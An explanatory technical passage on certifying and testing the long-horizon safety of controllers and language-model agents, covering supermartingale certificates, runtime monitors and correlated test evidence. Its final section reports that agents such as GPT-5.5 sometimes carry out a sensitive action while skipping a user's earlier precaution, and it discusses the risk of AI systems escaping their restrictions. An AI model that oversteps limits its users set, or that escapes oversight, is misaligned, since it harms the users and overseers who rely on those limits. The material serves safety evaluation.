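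In their tests, Žikelić and colleagues reported the highest probability they could prove within three hours. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, fixed the target at 0.95 and worked with stochastic differential equations, which describe motion in continuous time with Brownian noise.

| System | Proved by | Probability of reaching the target safely | Computing time |
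|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two variables | Žikelić and colleagues | at least 0.933 | up to 3 hours |
| Inverted pendulum | Žikelić and colleagues | at least 0.921 | up to 3 hours |
| Steering past two obstacles | Žikelić and colleagues | at least 0.904 | up to 3 hours |
| Inverted pendulum with limited torque | Kong and colleagues | at least 0.95 | 5 minutes |
| Lorenz system, chaotic without control, three variables | Kong and colleagues | at least 0.95 | 3.9 hours |
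| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, three variables | Kong and colleagues | at least 0.95 | 23 hours |

Training the controller together with the certificate can make a certificate possible to find. Žikelić and colleagues started from barely trained controllers and found no certificate for any of their three systems while the controllers stayed fixed. When they trained the controllers too, they proved bounds of 0.967 for the linear system and 0.809 for the obstacle system, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

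Kong and colleagues combine the learner and the verifier. They divide the states into cells, compute how badly each condition could fail in each cell, and train on the sum of these worst cases. Once the sum reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere. To save memory, they split only the worst cells and merge neighbouring cells where the conditions hold easily. The number of cells and the running time still rise steeply with the number of variables. For one family of test systems with a fixed controller, the proof took 607 cells and 14 seconds with two variables, and 342,208 cells and 32 hours with five. An earlier method ran out of memory with three variables.

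For larger systems they sample states instead of dividing them into cells. With 100,000 samples they obtained a certificate for a ten-variable system in under ten seconds, with a stated probability of 0.9999. But the conditions may fail on up to 0.13% of the sampled distribution, and the 0.9999 holds only if they are true there too. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.13% of the domain's volume has sides about half as long as the domain's, so the system could spend most of its time inside it.

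Reinforcement learning already produces a function with roughly the right shape for a certificate. A policy's value function is the total reward it expects from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Suppose the system earns a reward of 1 at every step in a goal that it never leaves. A state $n$ steps from the goal then has the value $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting this from the largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives a score that falls by $\gamma^{n-1}$ at the next step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for policies that meet their requirement with probability one, and confirms it on a small grid world where the values could be computed exactly.

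A learned value function would still need checking. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 500 steps from the goal has a score of 99.3, which falls by only 0.007 at the next step. A small training error could reverse that decrease, and a loose Lipschitz bound could prevent the verifier from confirming the decrease even where it holds.

A search can also fail because no certificate of the required kind exists. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates*, show that for systems with countably many states, such as programs with integer variables, a certificate exists whenever a requirement such as "if the battery runs low infinitely often, the robot visits the charger infinitely often" holds with probability one. If the requirement holds with a lower probability, certificates can prove a lower bound as close to that probability as desired. The theorem doesn't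 cover systems with continuous positions or provide a way to find the certificates.

### A certificate that rises in the dark

The experiments above give the controller the true state instead of a camera image, and nobody has a formula for the image that each state produces. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes AI components as black boxes known only by their inputs and outputs. An engineer can measure a perception network's errors on test frames, add them to the noise, and then run the learner–verifier loop as before. But the loop averages over the errors as if they were independent from step to step, so an error that persists while the lighting stays the same can invalidate the certificate, as the misaligned camera did for the hovering drone.

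Suppose a robot stands 50 cm from the edge of a loading platform and must get 2 metres away from it. At each step it estimates the direction of the edge from a camera image, then moves 10 cm the opposite way. The estimate is right 90% of the time in good light but only 40% of the time in the dark, where shadows mislead the network. One run in five takes place in the dark, so the accuracy over all test frames is 80%.

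Let $d$ be the distance from the edge in steps of 10 cm, and take $V = 3^{-d}$ as the certificate. It equals 1 at the edge and $1/243$, or 0.004, at the start. A correct move divides the score by 3 and a wrong move multiplies it by 3, so its expected value changes at each step by a factor of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{all frames:}\quad & 0.8\times\tfrac13 + 0.2\times 3 = 0.87,\\
\text{good light:}\quad & 0.9\times\tfrac13 + 0.1\times 3 = 0.60,\\
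\text{dark:}\quad & 0.4\times\tfrac13 + 0.6\times 3 = 1.93.
\end{aligned}$$

Averaged over all frames, the score falls by 13% per step, so the certificate appears to prove that the robot falls off in at most 0.4% of runs. In the dark, the expected score nearly doubles at each step, and the robot falls off in 99.8% of runs. Overall it falls off in 20% of runs, about 50 times the certified figure. The certificate would be valid if the lighting were redrawn at every step, and the pooled chain for the taxiing aircraft relied on the same mistaken assumption.

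The robot's own history would reveal the problem. After two wrong moves at the start, the probability that the run is in the dark is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6^2}{0.2\times0.6^2+0.8\times0.1^2} = 0.9.$$

Given that history, the expected score rises by 80% at the next step.

### Two remedies and their cost

The engineer can add lighting to the state, so the certificate has one value for each combination of distance and lighting. If the lighting stays the same throughout a run, this amounts to a separate certificate for each lighting condition. In good light, $9^{-d}$ never rises on average and bounds the chance of a fall at 0.00002. In the dark, this controller has no useful certificate, because the robot tends to move towards the edge.

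Alternatively, she can keep a single certificate and require that its expected value not rise under any condition. The proof then holds however the lighting changes during the run, so she doesn't need a model of when it gets dark. But the worst condition determines the bound for every run.

The table gives the tightest bound of the form $z^d$ for each approach, first for the original network and then for one that is right 60% of the time in the dark.

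| Certificate | Dark accuracy 40% | Dark accuracy 60% | Valid when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over all frames | 0.00098 | 0.00025 | lighting is redrawn at every step |
| Lighting added to the state, averaged over runs | 0.20 | 0.026 | lighting is constant during a run |
| No rise allowed in any lighting | no guarantee | 0.13 | lighting changes in any way |

With the better network, the single certificate gives a risk of 0.13 even for a run in daylight, where the true risk is about 0.00002, but the verifier only has to repeat its check at each grid point for each condition. Adding the lighting to the state also only doubles the grid if there are two conditions, but a continuous brightness level is an extra state variable. In tests by Kong and colleagues, each extra variable multiplied the number of cells by 6 to 12. Like the separate lighting chains for the taxiing aircraft, both remedies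 cover only the conditions that have labelled images.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives a general method for adding unknown constants to the state of a Markov decision process (MDP), a random system in which a controller chooses the actions. Its running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. One unknown parameter shifts every step and another scales the noise, while the controller can push the walk forward by up to 0.6 per step. If the shift is −1, the walk drifts backwards by at least 0.15 per step even with the strongest push, whatever the noise scale. The method therefore also searches for the parameter values at which the requirement can be met.

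Mallik and Žikelić's controllers may choose actions that depend on the parameter. This works for a constant that engineers can measure before the run, such as a payload. In the platform example, the controller would need to receive information on whether the camera's readings are currently misleading. Without that information, it needs a single policy that works in every condition. Their implementation also covers only systems with polynomial equations, and they tested it on random walks.

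### Betting against the certificate

An engineer who can't list every condition in advance can check during operation whether the certificate still holds. A single step can't show this, because the certificate's score is allowed to rise by chance. Testing at every step with a 5% false-alarm rate would soon produce a false alarm. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* with a betting scheme that uses a single stream of observed states.

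The monitor tracks a value called its wealth, which starts at 1. At each step, it subtracts the permitted change in the certificate from the observed change and divides by the largest possible loss, which gives a number $W$ that is never below −1. It then multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda W$, where $\lambda$ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before $W$ is observed. The monitor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. If the certificate's condition holds, $W$ is zero or negative on average, so the expected wealth cannot grow, however the stakes are chosen. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising an alarm is then at most 0.05, however long the run.

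In their example, a robot moves towards a target in small steps and slips backwards by the same distance on a quarter of them. With their scaling, a slip gives $W = 3/4$ and a forward step gives $W = -1/4$. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected wealth stays constant. If a slope raises the slip probability to one half, the wealth grows by about 10% per step and typically reaches 20 after a little over 30 steps.

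Smaller faults take much longer to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a detection bound for faults that keep the average of $W$ at $\epsilon$ or higher, as long as $W$ never exceeds 1. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, a monitor that puts all its wealth on the right constant stake raises an alarm within about 4,800 steps with probability at least 0.95. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples this bound.

The tests also included monitors that learn their stakes from past results, either weighting all past steps equally or giving more weight to steps that began near the current state. The table covers simulated systems for which it was possible to calculate exactly when the condition failed. The linear system's fault was a weaker control signal.

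| System and fault | Steps on which the condition failed | Alarms in 50 runs, equal weights | Alarms in 50 runs, nearby states weighted more | Median delay in steps, nearby states weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
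| Linear system, 5% weaker control | 100% | 19 | 16 | – |
| Linear system, 20% weaker control | 100% | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

In the building and the tanks, the condition held on average along the run but failed in some regions, so a monitor that pooled all steps found nothing. The delays matter as much as the alarm counts. At thirty steps a second, a delay of 732 steps would last 24 seconds and one of 28,507 steps would last 16 minutes, while an undetected van causes a collision within a few seconds. The 5% fault in the linear system went undetected in more than half the runs, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate holds.

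The monitor also needs the true state. If it used the platform robot's own camera, each wrong move would look like a move away from the edge, so the monitor's wealth would fall as the robot approached the edge. With an independent distance sensor, even a crude monitor that staked everything at every step would work. Its wealth would equal the current score divided by the starting score, and the alarm would sound whenever the robot came within 20 cm of the edge.

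### Updating the risk as observations arrive

Instead of testing whether the certificate holds, an engineer can trust the model and recompute the chance of a violation from what has happened so far. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Feng, An and Xu, in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, presented a method for observations that place the state inside a known region at certain times. One function gives an upper bound $p$ on the probability that the system produces these observations and has a violation afterwards. Another gives a lower bound $q$ on the probability of the observations themselves. By the definition of conditional probability,

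$$P(\text{no violation} \mid \text{observations}) \ge 1-\frac{p}{q}.$$

A slow calculation, done before the run, finds a certificate for the time after the last observation. When an observation arrives, the program works backwards from it to the start of the run to update $p$ and $q$. In tests on nine small systems with polynomial equations, the update took at most 0.05 seconds with two observations and between 0.2 and 5.6 seconds with five. In one system the guaranteed probability rose from 0.504 to 0.963 after five observations, and in another it fell from 0.704 to 0.124.

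If the model of the platform robot includes the lighting, an update can change the risk substantially. The chance of a fall is 0.20 before the run. It rises to 0.90 after two moves towards the edge and drops to 0.05 after two moves away. If the model left out the lighting and used the pooled accuracy of 80%, two moves towards the edge would raise the calculated risk only from 0.001 to 0.016.

Rare observations weaken the guarantee, because a small $q$ magnifies any looseness in the bound $p$. If $p$ is too high by 0.001 and the observations had a probability of 0.01, the guaranteed probability is too low by 0.1. Feng and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent with a known distribution, and that the state was in each observed region. If a camera detects a clear road when a van is ahead, the last assumption fails and the update raises the calculated probability of safety even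 though the danger has increased.

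## How much test evidence does a long-horizon claim need?

A certificate depends on a model of the machine and its disturbances. An engineer who doesn't trust her model can run the machine and count violations instead. Suppose she wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the machine has at least a 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps (about five and a half minutes at 30 steps per second) without a violation. The 95% confidence means that a machine whose chance is below 99% would pass her test at most 5% of the time.

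### Counting steps and counting episodes

If each step carries the same independent violation probability $e$, the target is $(1-e)^{10{,}000} \ge 0.99$, so $e$ can be at most about one in a million. A machine at exactly this limit gets through $n$ steps without a violation with probability $(1-e)^n$, which has to fall to 0.05:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx 2.98 \text{ million steps}.$$

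That takes about 28 hours of operation. Alternatively, the engineer can run episodes of 10,000 steps and count only whether each one was clean. A machine at the limit passes all $m$ episodes with probability $0.99^m$, which falls below 0.05 at $m = 299$, or 2.99 million steps.

The totals agree because $(1-e)^{10{,}000\,m}$ equals $\big((1-e)^{10{,}000}\big)^m$, and the small difference comes from rounding up to a whole episode. Counting steps instead of episodes therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed. For a horizon of $T$ steps and a tolerated risk of $\delta$, either method takes about $3T/\delta$ steps, where 3 approximates $\ln 20$.

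The machine also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. With half the permitted risk, it completes 299 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time, and with a tenth of the permitted risk, 74% of the time. If the engineer decides in advance to tolerate one violation, she needs 473 episodes to support the same claim, and if she tolerates two, she needs 628.

The episode count requires only that the episodes be independent draws from the conditions of use, and steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way. The step count requires independent steps, which she could get by taking one random frame from each of three million separate drives. By the union bound, a clean result would then support the claim however errors cluster in operation, but she would need far more than the 299 drives that the episode count requires.

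### Many steps from a few drives

Real test frames come from long drives, and frames from one drive share the same light, road and weather. In the worst case, whatever makes a drive dangerous is fixed at its start, so each drive counts as one test however long it lasts. If $m$ independent drives are all clean, the engineer can claim at 95% confidence that a new drive is clean with probability at least $0.05^{1/m}$. The table applies this bound to three million steps without a violation.

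| How the steps were collected | Survival over 10,000 steps, if all steps are independent | Survival over 10,000 steps, if only drives are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 drives of 10,000 steps | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| 30 drives of 100,000 steps | at least 0.99 | at least 0.90 |
| 3 drives of 1,000,000 steps | at least 0.99 | at least 0.37 |

Most dependence lies between these extremes, and engineers describe it with an effective sample size, the number of independent steps that would provide the same evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the two-state burst model for software tests. As in the detector example, when bursts average 20 steps, 20 consecutive steps count as one independent step, so three million consecutive steps count as 150,000 independent ones. If all three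 million are clean, the 95% bound on the share of unsafe steps is one in 50,000, compared with one in a million for independent steps.

This twentyfold loss does not weaken the claim about 10,000 steps, because violations also come in bursts during operation, with only one new burst for every 20 unsafe steps. The test bounds the rate of new bursts at about one in a million per step, which gives the same 99% survival as before. An engineer who instead puts the bound on unsafe steps, one in 50,000, into the geometric formula would get only 82%. A more dangerous mistake is to treat the test steps as independent but divide the resulting rate by 20 because violations cluster in operation. This would give 99.95%, understating the risk by a factor of 20.

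The loss is larger when the test contains errors and the aim is to measure their rate. For rare errors, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the probability that an error follows an error. If bursts average 20 frames, $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the factor is 39. In a test of 10,000 consecutive frames with a 1% error rate, the standard error is then 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

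### Why software failures cluster

Software engineers faced this problem before they used neural networks for perception. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing on cases drawn at random with the same probabilities as in real use. For control software, the cases arrive as a sequence, and their order matters.

Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (1993) gave experimental and theoretical evidence that the inputs on which a program fails often form connected regions, which he called "blob" defects. Successive inputs to a real-time system are usually similar, so they trace a path, and the program fails while the path is inside such a region.

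Suppose an input takes whole values from 0 to 1,000 and the software fails on values above 990. Independent random tests would find the fault after about 100 attempts on average. If the input instead starts at 500 and randomly moves up or down by one at each step, it takes about 732,000 steps on average to reach a failing value, or nearly seven hours at thirty steps a second. Although the software fails on about 1% of possible values, it has about an 88% chance of running 100,000 steps without failing. Just after the input leaves the failing range, the chance of another failure at the next step is one half. The longer the software then runs without failing, the farther the input has probably moved from that range. Bishop found that the failure probability falls with the time since the last failure.

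In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues also expect positive correlation between failures because physical variables follow a trajectory, and they define a system failure over several cycles, as in the van example. Software can also corrupt its internal state when it fails, which makes the next failure more likely. Yet in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) complained that much of the software reliability literature did not seriously address dependence between failures.

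### What correlated tests can support

An assessor seldom knows how strongly her test results are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let her include that doubt in the calculation. Their method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from the assessor's beliefs before testing and updates them with the results. She does not have to specify these beliefs in full. For the case here, two matter:

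- With probability $\theta$, the software meets an engineering goal, a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$ per test.
- With probability $\varphi$, successive test results are positively correlated.

Salako and Zhao then search every complete set of beliefs that fits these statements and report the lowest resulting confidence that the failure probability is below a required bound $b$. After $n$ tests without a failure, that confidence is very nearly

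$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\varphi)(1-b)^n + \varphi(1-b)}.$$

The term with $\theta$ represents software that only just meets the goal. The middle term in the denominator represents software at the bound $b$ with independent tests, and soon becomes negligible as $n$ grows. The last term represents software at the bound whose tests are perfectly correlated. These tests either all pass or all fail, so the software passes with probability $1-b$ however many tests the assessor runs.

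Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 failure-free tests and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below $4.7\times10^{-5}$. Setting $\theta = 0.7$ reproduces this figure, and the table gives the formula's results for other values of $\varphi$.

| Prior belief in positive correlation, $\varphi$ | Bound on the failure probability at 99% confidence |
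|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000047 |
| 0.1% | 0.000052 |
| 0.2% | 0.000062 |
| 0.25% | 0.000080 |
| 0.29% | 0.10 |
| 0.35% | 0.26 |

Salako and Zhao report a bound of 0.1 at a doubt of 0.35%, which is lower than the formula gives with $\theta = 0.7$. Either way, the claim fails at a doubt well under 1%. For 99% confidence, the unfavourable explanations can have at most 1/99 of the weight of the favourable one. Once the doubt about correlation alone exceeds that, no small bound is possible.

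More failure-free tests can lower confidence in the software. With $\varphi = 0.1\%$ and a required bound of $10^{-4}$, the confidence is 99.6% after 100,000 clean tests but only 3% after a million. Software with a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ would be expected to fail about ten times in a million tests, so perfectly correlated tests become a better explanation for the clean record. For instance, every test may have been easy, or the program that checks the results may overlook failures. The result is deliberately pessimistic because the method assumes that good software is no better than the goal of $10^{-5}$.

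Correlation does little harm in several cases. A small doubt about independence barely changes the bound, as the upper rows of the table show. Doubt about negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, has no noticeable effect when all the tests pass. If the software might have no faults, so that $\epsilon = 0$, more clean tests always raise the confidence, up to a limit of $\theta/(\theta+(1-b)\varphi)$. With $\theta = 0.7$ and $\varphi = 0.35\%$, that limit is 99.5%. Salako and Zhao think a simple reactor protection system could be fault-free, but not self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

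A few failures can even help, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation between tests. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the testing required.

These bounds concern the share of tests that fail. Salako and Zhao leave the probability of a future failure-free run when outcomes are correlated to later work. An engineer can get closer to the long-run claim by making each test a complete episode under freshly drawn conditions, which removes most sources of correlation. Some remain, such as when every test runs in a season without snow or the violation detector overlooks the same kind of near miss every time.

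### Ten times the horizon

The number of steps needed is about $3T/\delta$, so a claim over ten times the horizon at the same risk needs ten times as many steps. For a 99% claim, the number of episodes stays at 299, but each is ten times longer. If the horizon is an hour, that means 299 hours without a failure. Showing that vehicles meet the European Commission's indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour would take about 30 million hours without a fatality, or 3.4 years for 1,000 vehicles driving day and night.

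According to *Certified Control* (2021), self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles in road tests without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo had claimed 20 million miles by then. Any code change also invalidates the earlier evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million by counting evidence from before the road tests, so the lower figure depends on how well an assessor can justify that evidence.

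Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the probability that software will handle its next $m$ demands correctly. If the assessor initially considers every failure probability equally likely, a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands correctly requires 4,602 failure-free test demands, about 100 times the horizon. The same rule gives 990,000 failure-free steps for a horizon of 10,000. This is a third of the earlier figure because it averages over the assessor's uncertainty instead of requiring 95% confidence. If she can justify only a few prior probabilities and assumes the worst case for the rest, the 46-demand horizon requires between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands. One failure during testing raises the requirement to between 52,000 and 63,000 demands. All these figures assume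 independent demands.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that purely statistical validation is infeasible and proposes a formal model of safe driving. Proofs and tests work better together, because a proof can limit what the tests have to cover. Suppose a proof shows that a delivery robot can violate its safety requirement only while passing a pedestrian, and it passes two pedestrians an hour. To claim a 99% chance of an hour without violations, the risk per encounter can be at most about 0.5%, which takes 598 clean encounters to demonstrate with 95% confidence. If staging each encounter takes a minute, the tests take about 10 hours, compared with 299 hours of ordinary operation without the proof.

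The staged encounters have to resemble real ones, and the proof has to be correct about the rest of the hour. The number of tests still grows with the horizon, and a claim over ten hours needs about 6,000 encounters. The number would stop growing only if a proof also bounded the total number of encounters or showed that the risk from later encounters shrinks fast enough.

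## Does the same arithmetic apply to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or pay an invoice. Like a car, it runs in a closed loop. At each step the model reads its instructions and the record of the run so far and proposes a tool call. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the record. However, an agent can cause harm in far fewer steps than a car. The car in the van example has to miss 45 frames in a row to crash, but an agent can delete a database with a single call.

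These agents now attempt long tasks without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The survival formula needs the number of chances to do harm in a run, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

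### Counting opportunities

A violation is a tool call, or a resulting state, that crosses a boundary the user has set. In one test by Shen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete a data file but to make a backup first. After 84 messages on unrelated subjects, such as Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The agent can violate the instruction only when it deletes the file, so the run contains one opportunity for a violation.

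Dividing the risk by the number of messages would repeat the frame-rate mistake. If the one deletion in an 84-message run goes wrong 12.4% of the time, the rate is about 0.15% per message. For an agent that makes 84 deletions in 84 messages, that rate gives a 12% chance of a violation. But if each deletion carried a constant 12.4% risk, a violation would be almost certain.

Checking each call in isolation can also miss violations. Several calls that are each permitted can together produce an unacceptable state. Order matters too: if data must be backed up before it is deleted, a backup made afterward doesn't undo the violation. Shen and colleagues therefore check both the order of the calls and the final state.

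### Instructions given many turns earlier

The experiment used 103 scenarios covering email, files, finance and three other kinds of tool use. Each contained one sensitive action and one required precaution. Every scenario had four versions, with a short or a long history and with or without a reminder of the precaution when the task resumed. The long histories had 56 to 160 harmless messages. Each model ran every version five times.

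OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs in three of the four versions, and in 12.4% of runs in the fourth, which combined a long history with no reminder. Shen and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts a failure only if the model completed the same task safely when given the reminder after the same long history. By that measure, GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5% of matched pairs, with a 95% interval of 6.4% to 17.1%. The other six models' rates ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

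Shen and colleagues connect this result to their proposition that a violation is eventually certain to occur if lower bounds on the hazard at each step sum to infinity. The sum would be infinite, for instance, if the history stayed above a certain length and the hazard at such lengths never fell below a fixed positive level.

The experiment doesn't test that assumption. Each scenario ends after one sensitive action, so 11.5% is a share of matched cases. If the hazard were 12.4% at every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in ten opportunities would be 73%. But an agent that has already made nine backups in the same conversation may be more likely to make the tenth, and software that clears the history or repeats the instructions may lower the hazard.

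*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes longer runs in which agents with and without a memory handled the same streams of emails, and those with memory accumulated more violations. But the mix of emails also changed over time, so the cumulative counts don't show whether the hazard rises as the memory fills.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard for such agents. When the user states a precaution, a language model turns it into a rule, and a fixed program later checks every relevant tool call against the rule before the call takes effect. With the guard, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs. If the five repetitions of a scenario add no independent evidence, the result amounts to 103 tests without a violation, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 2.9% at 95% confidence. At a 2.9% rate, the chance of at least one violation over 50 new opportunities would be 77%.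 The guard extracts each rule only once, so if it misses a rule, every later opportunity is unprotected.

### Certifying a chain of stages

Some agents work through a fixed series of stages. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies one that protects computer networks. The first stage detects attacks in network traffic and classifies their type, and the second identifies the variant. Each stage outputs a conformal set of possible answers that misses the true one with probability at most 0.05. By the union bound, the probability that at least one stage misses is at most 0.10.

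That sum counts a run twice if both stages miss. For two stages with miss probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the exact value is

$$P(\text{a miss in either stage}) = p_1 + p_2 - q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that both miss. With independent misses at 0.05 each, $q$ is 0.0025 and the total is 0.0975. At the average correlation that Li measured, 0.298, $q$ rises to 0.017 and the total falls to 0.083.

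Li tested six language models on two sets of network traffic. Across these 12 combinations, the rate of a miss in either stage averaged 0.073, and the estimate based on the measured correlations averaged 0.086. The estimate is not a guarantee, because the correlations are uncertain. They averaged 0.01 on one set of traffic and 0.58 on the other. The correlation stayed about the same when a different model handled each stage, so it seems to come from inputs that are hard for every model.

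To obtain a guarantee, an auditor runs the chain on cases with known answers and computes an upper confidence limit on the share of runs with any miss. This limit averaged 0.086, 13.7% tighter than the union bound. An auditor who has only separate limits for each stage and a lower limit on the overlap between the stages' misses gets about 0.099, 0.6% tighter than the union bound. The gain also depends on the size of the audit. With 397 audited runs on one set of traffic and 109 on the other, the limit on the whole chain was 0.124, looser than the union bound. It took 3,500 and 1,376 runs to reach 0.086, and five of the 12 combinations still had limits at or above about 0.10.

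With three or more stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair can understate the risk. If three stages each miss with probability $p$, always on the same runs, the true risk is $p$, but subtracting all three overlaps from the sum gives $3p - 3p = 0$. Li's correction links the stages in a tree, so that exactly one path connects any two, and subtracts only the overlaps along the links. Three stages have two links, so the bound is $3p - 2p = p$. The result is an upper bound on the risk for any number of stages.

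However, Li tested only two stages, and the audit size that Li proves sufficient to measure the overlaps grows at least with the square of the number of links. A chain of 100 stages would need about 10,000 times as many audited runs as a chain of two. Counting the runs that contain any miss avoids this growth. The results of either kind of audit hold only under conditions like those audited. When Li moved the first stage from one set of traffic to the other without recalibrating it, its sets missed the true answer in every test case, even for models that still ranked the right answer first 78% of the time.

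### Does the risk compound at all?

These calculations treat each run as a series of chances to fail, but the risk may depend mainly on what kind of system is running. The forum post *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk* raises this possibility for AI systems that could destroy the world. Its author had earlier argued that a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe per month has a risk of about 95% over five years, because $1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$.

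The post corrects this argument. The 5% may express doubt about whether the system is harmless or will cause a catastrophe on the first day. In that case the risk stays at 5% however long the system runs, and a system that survives the first day is safe. A commenter adds that the same holds if chance decides once, when the system is first switched on, whether its values are good or bad. Another, who runs software services for a living, observes that most of the risk of new software comes when it is first deployed.

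The opposing view is that a system carries a roughly constant risk for every second it runs, because it might at any time find a way out of its restrictions or reach a dangerous insight. The post's author still gives this view a lot of weight. When a commenter suggests estimating the chance that a system ever becomes dangerous, the author defends the per-second rate, arguing that some systems might become dangerous only after a very long time and that people may want to use them for limited periods.

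A third commenter identifies independence as the property that matters. Suppose 1% of possible questions make a model fail, and nobody knows which ones. Someone who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the model always answers the same question in the same way, someone who asks one question 100 times has a 1% chance. The fault is fixed from the start in both cases, but the risk compounds when the model keeps encountering new situations.

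The table compares the two simplest views, assuming that a fixed fault always causes a violation within the first month.

| Observation | Constant hazard of 5% a month | Fixed fault in 5% of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a violation after one month | 5% | 5% |
| Systems with a violation after 12 months | 46% | 5% |
| Risk in the next month after a clean first year | 5% | 0% |
| At least one violation among ten copies of the same system in a month | 40% | 5% |

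Results from the first month can't distinguish the two views, but results from longer runs and parallel copies can. A falling failure rate across many systems doesn't prove a fixed fault, because a mixture of systems with different constant hazards also produces a falling rate, as the hidden-fault example showed. An evaluator also has to run the same system repeatedly and check whether its failures recur in the same situations.

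### What repeated runs reveal

Most of the data concern failures to complete a task, which are far more common than safety violations but raise the same question. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this rate probably falls during a task.

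Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that the hazard falls during a task. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the overall curve looks as if the hazard were falling. Even a hazard that rises during each task can produce the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks, provided that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If the hazard falls during a run, the second hour of a long run is safer than the first hour of a new one, so both short runs succeed less often than one long run. If the hazard rises, or the task itself largely decides the outcome,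 both short runs succeed more often than one long run.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data release, the results for five leading models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. Zhao also cites an analysis of the same data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Either the hazard rises within a task, or agents can do some tasks and not others for reasons that human working time doesn't capture. According to Zhao, deciding between these explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths.

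Tests that vary task length directly give mixed results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs and finds that the geometric decline a constant hazard would produce fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs, in which the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. For most models, the initial drop was faster than the geometric formula predicts, which the paper attributes to agents persisting in an error. Persistence lowers the success rate only if agents could otherwise recover from a mistake, just as bursts of missed frames are worse than scattered ones only when the car can tolerate a miss.

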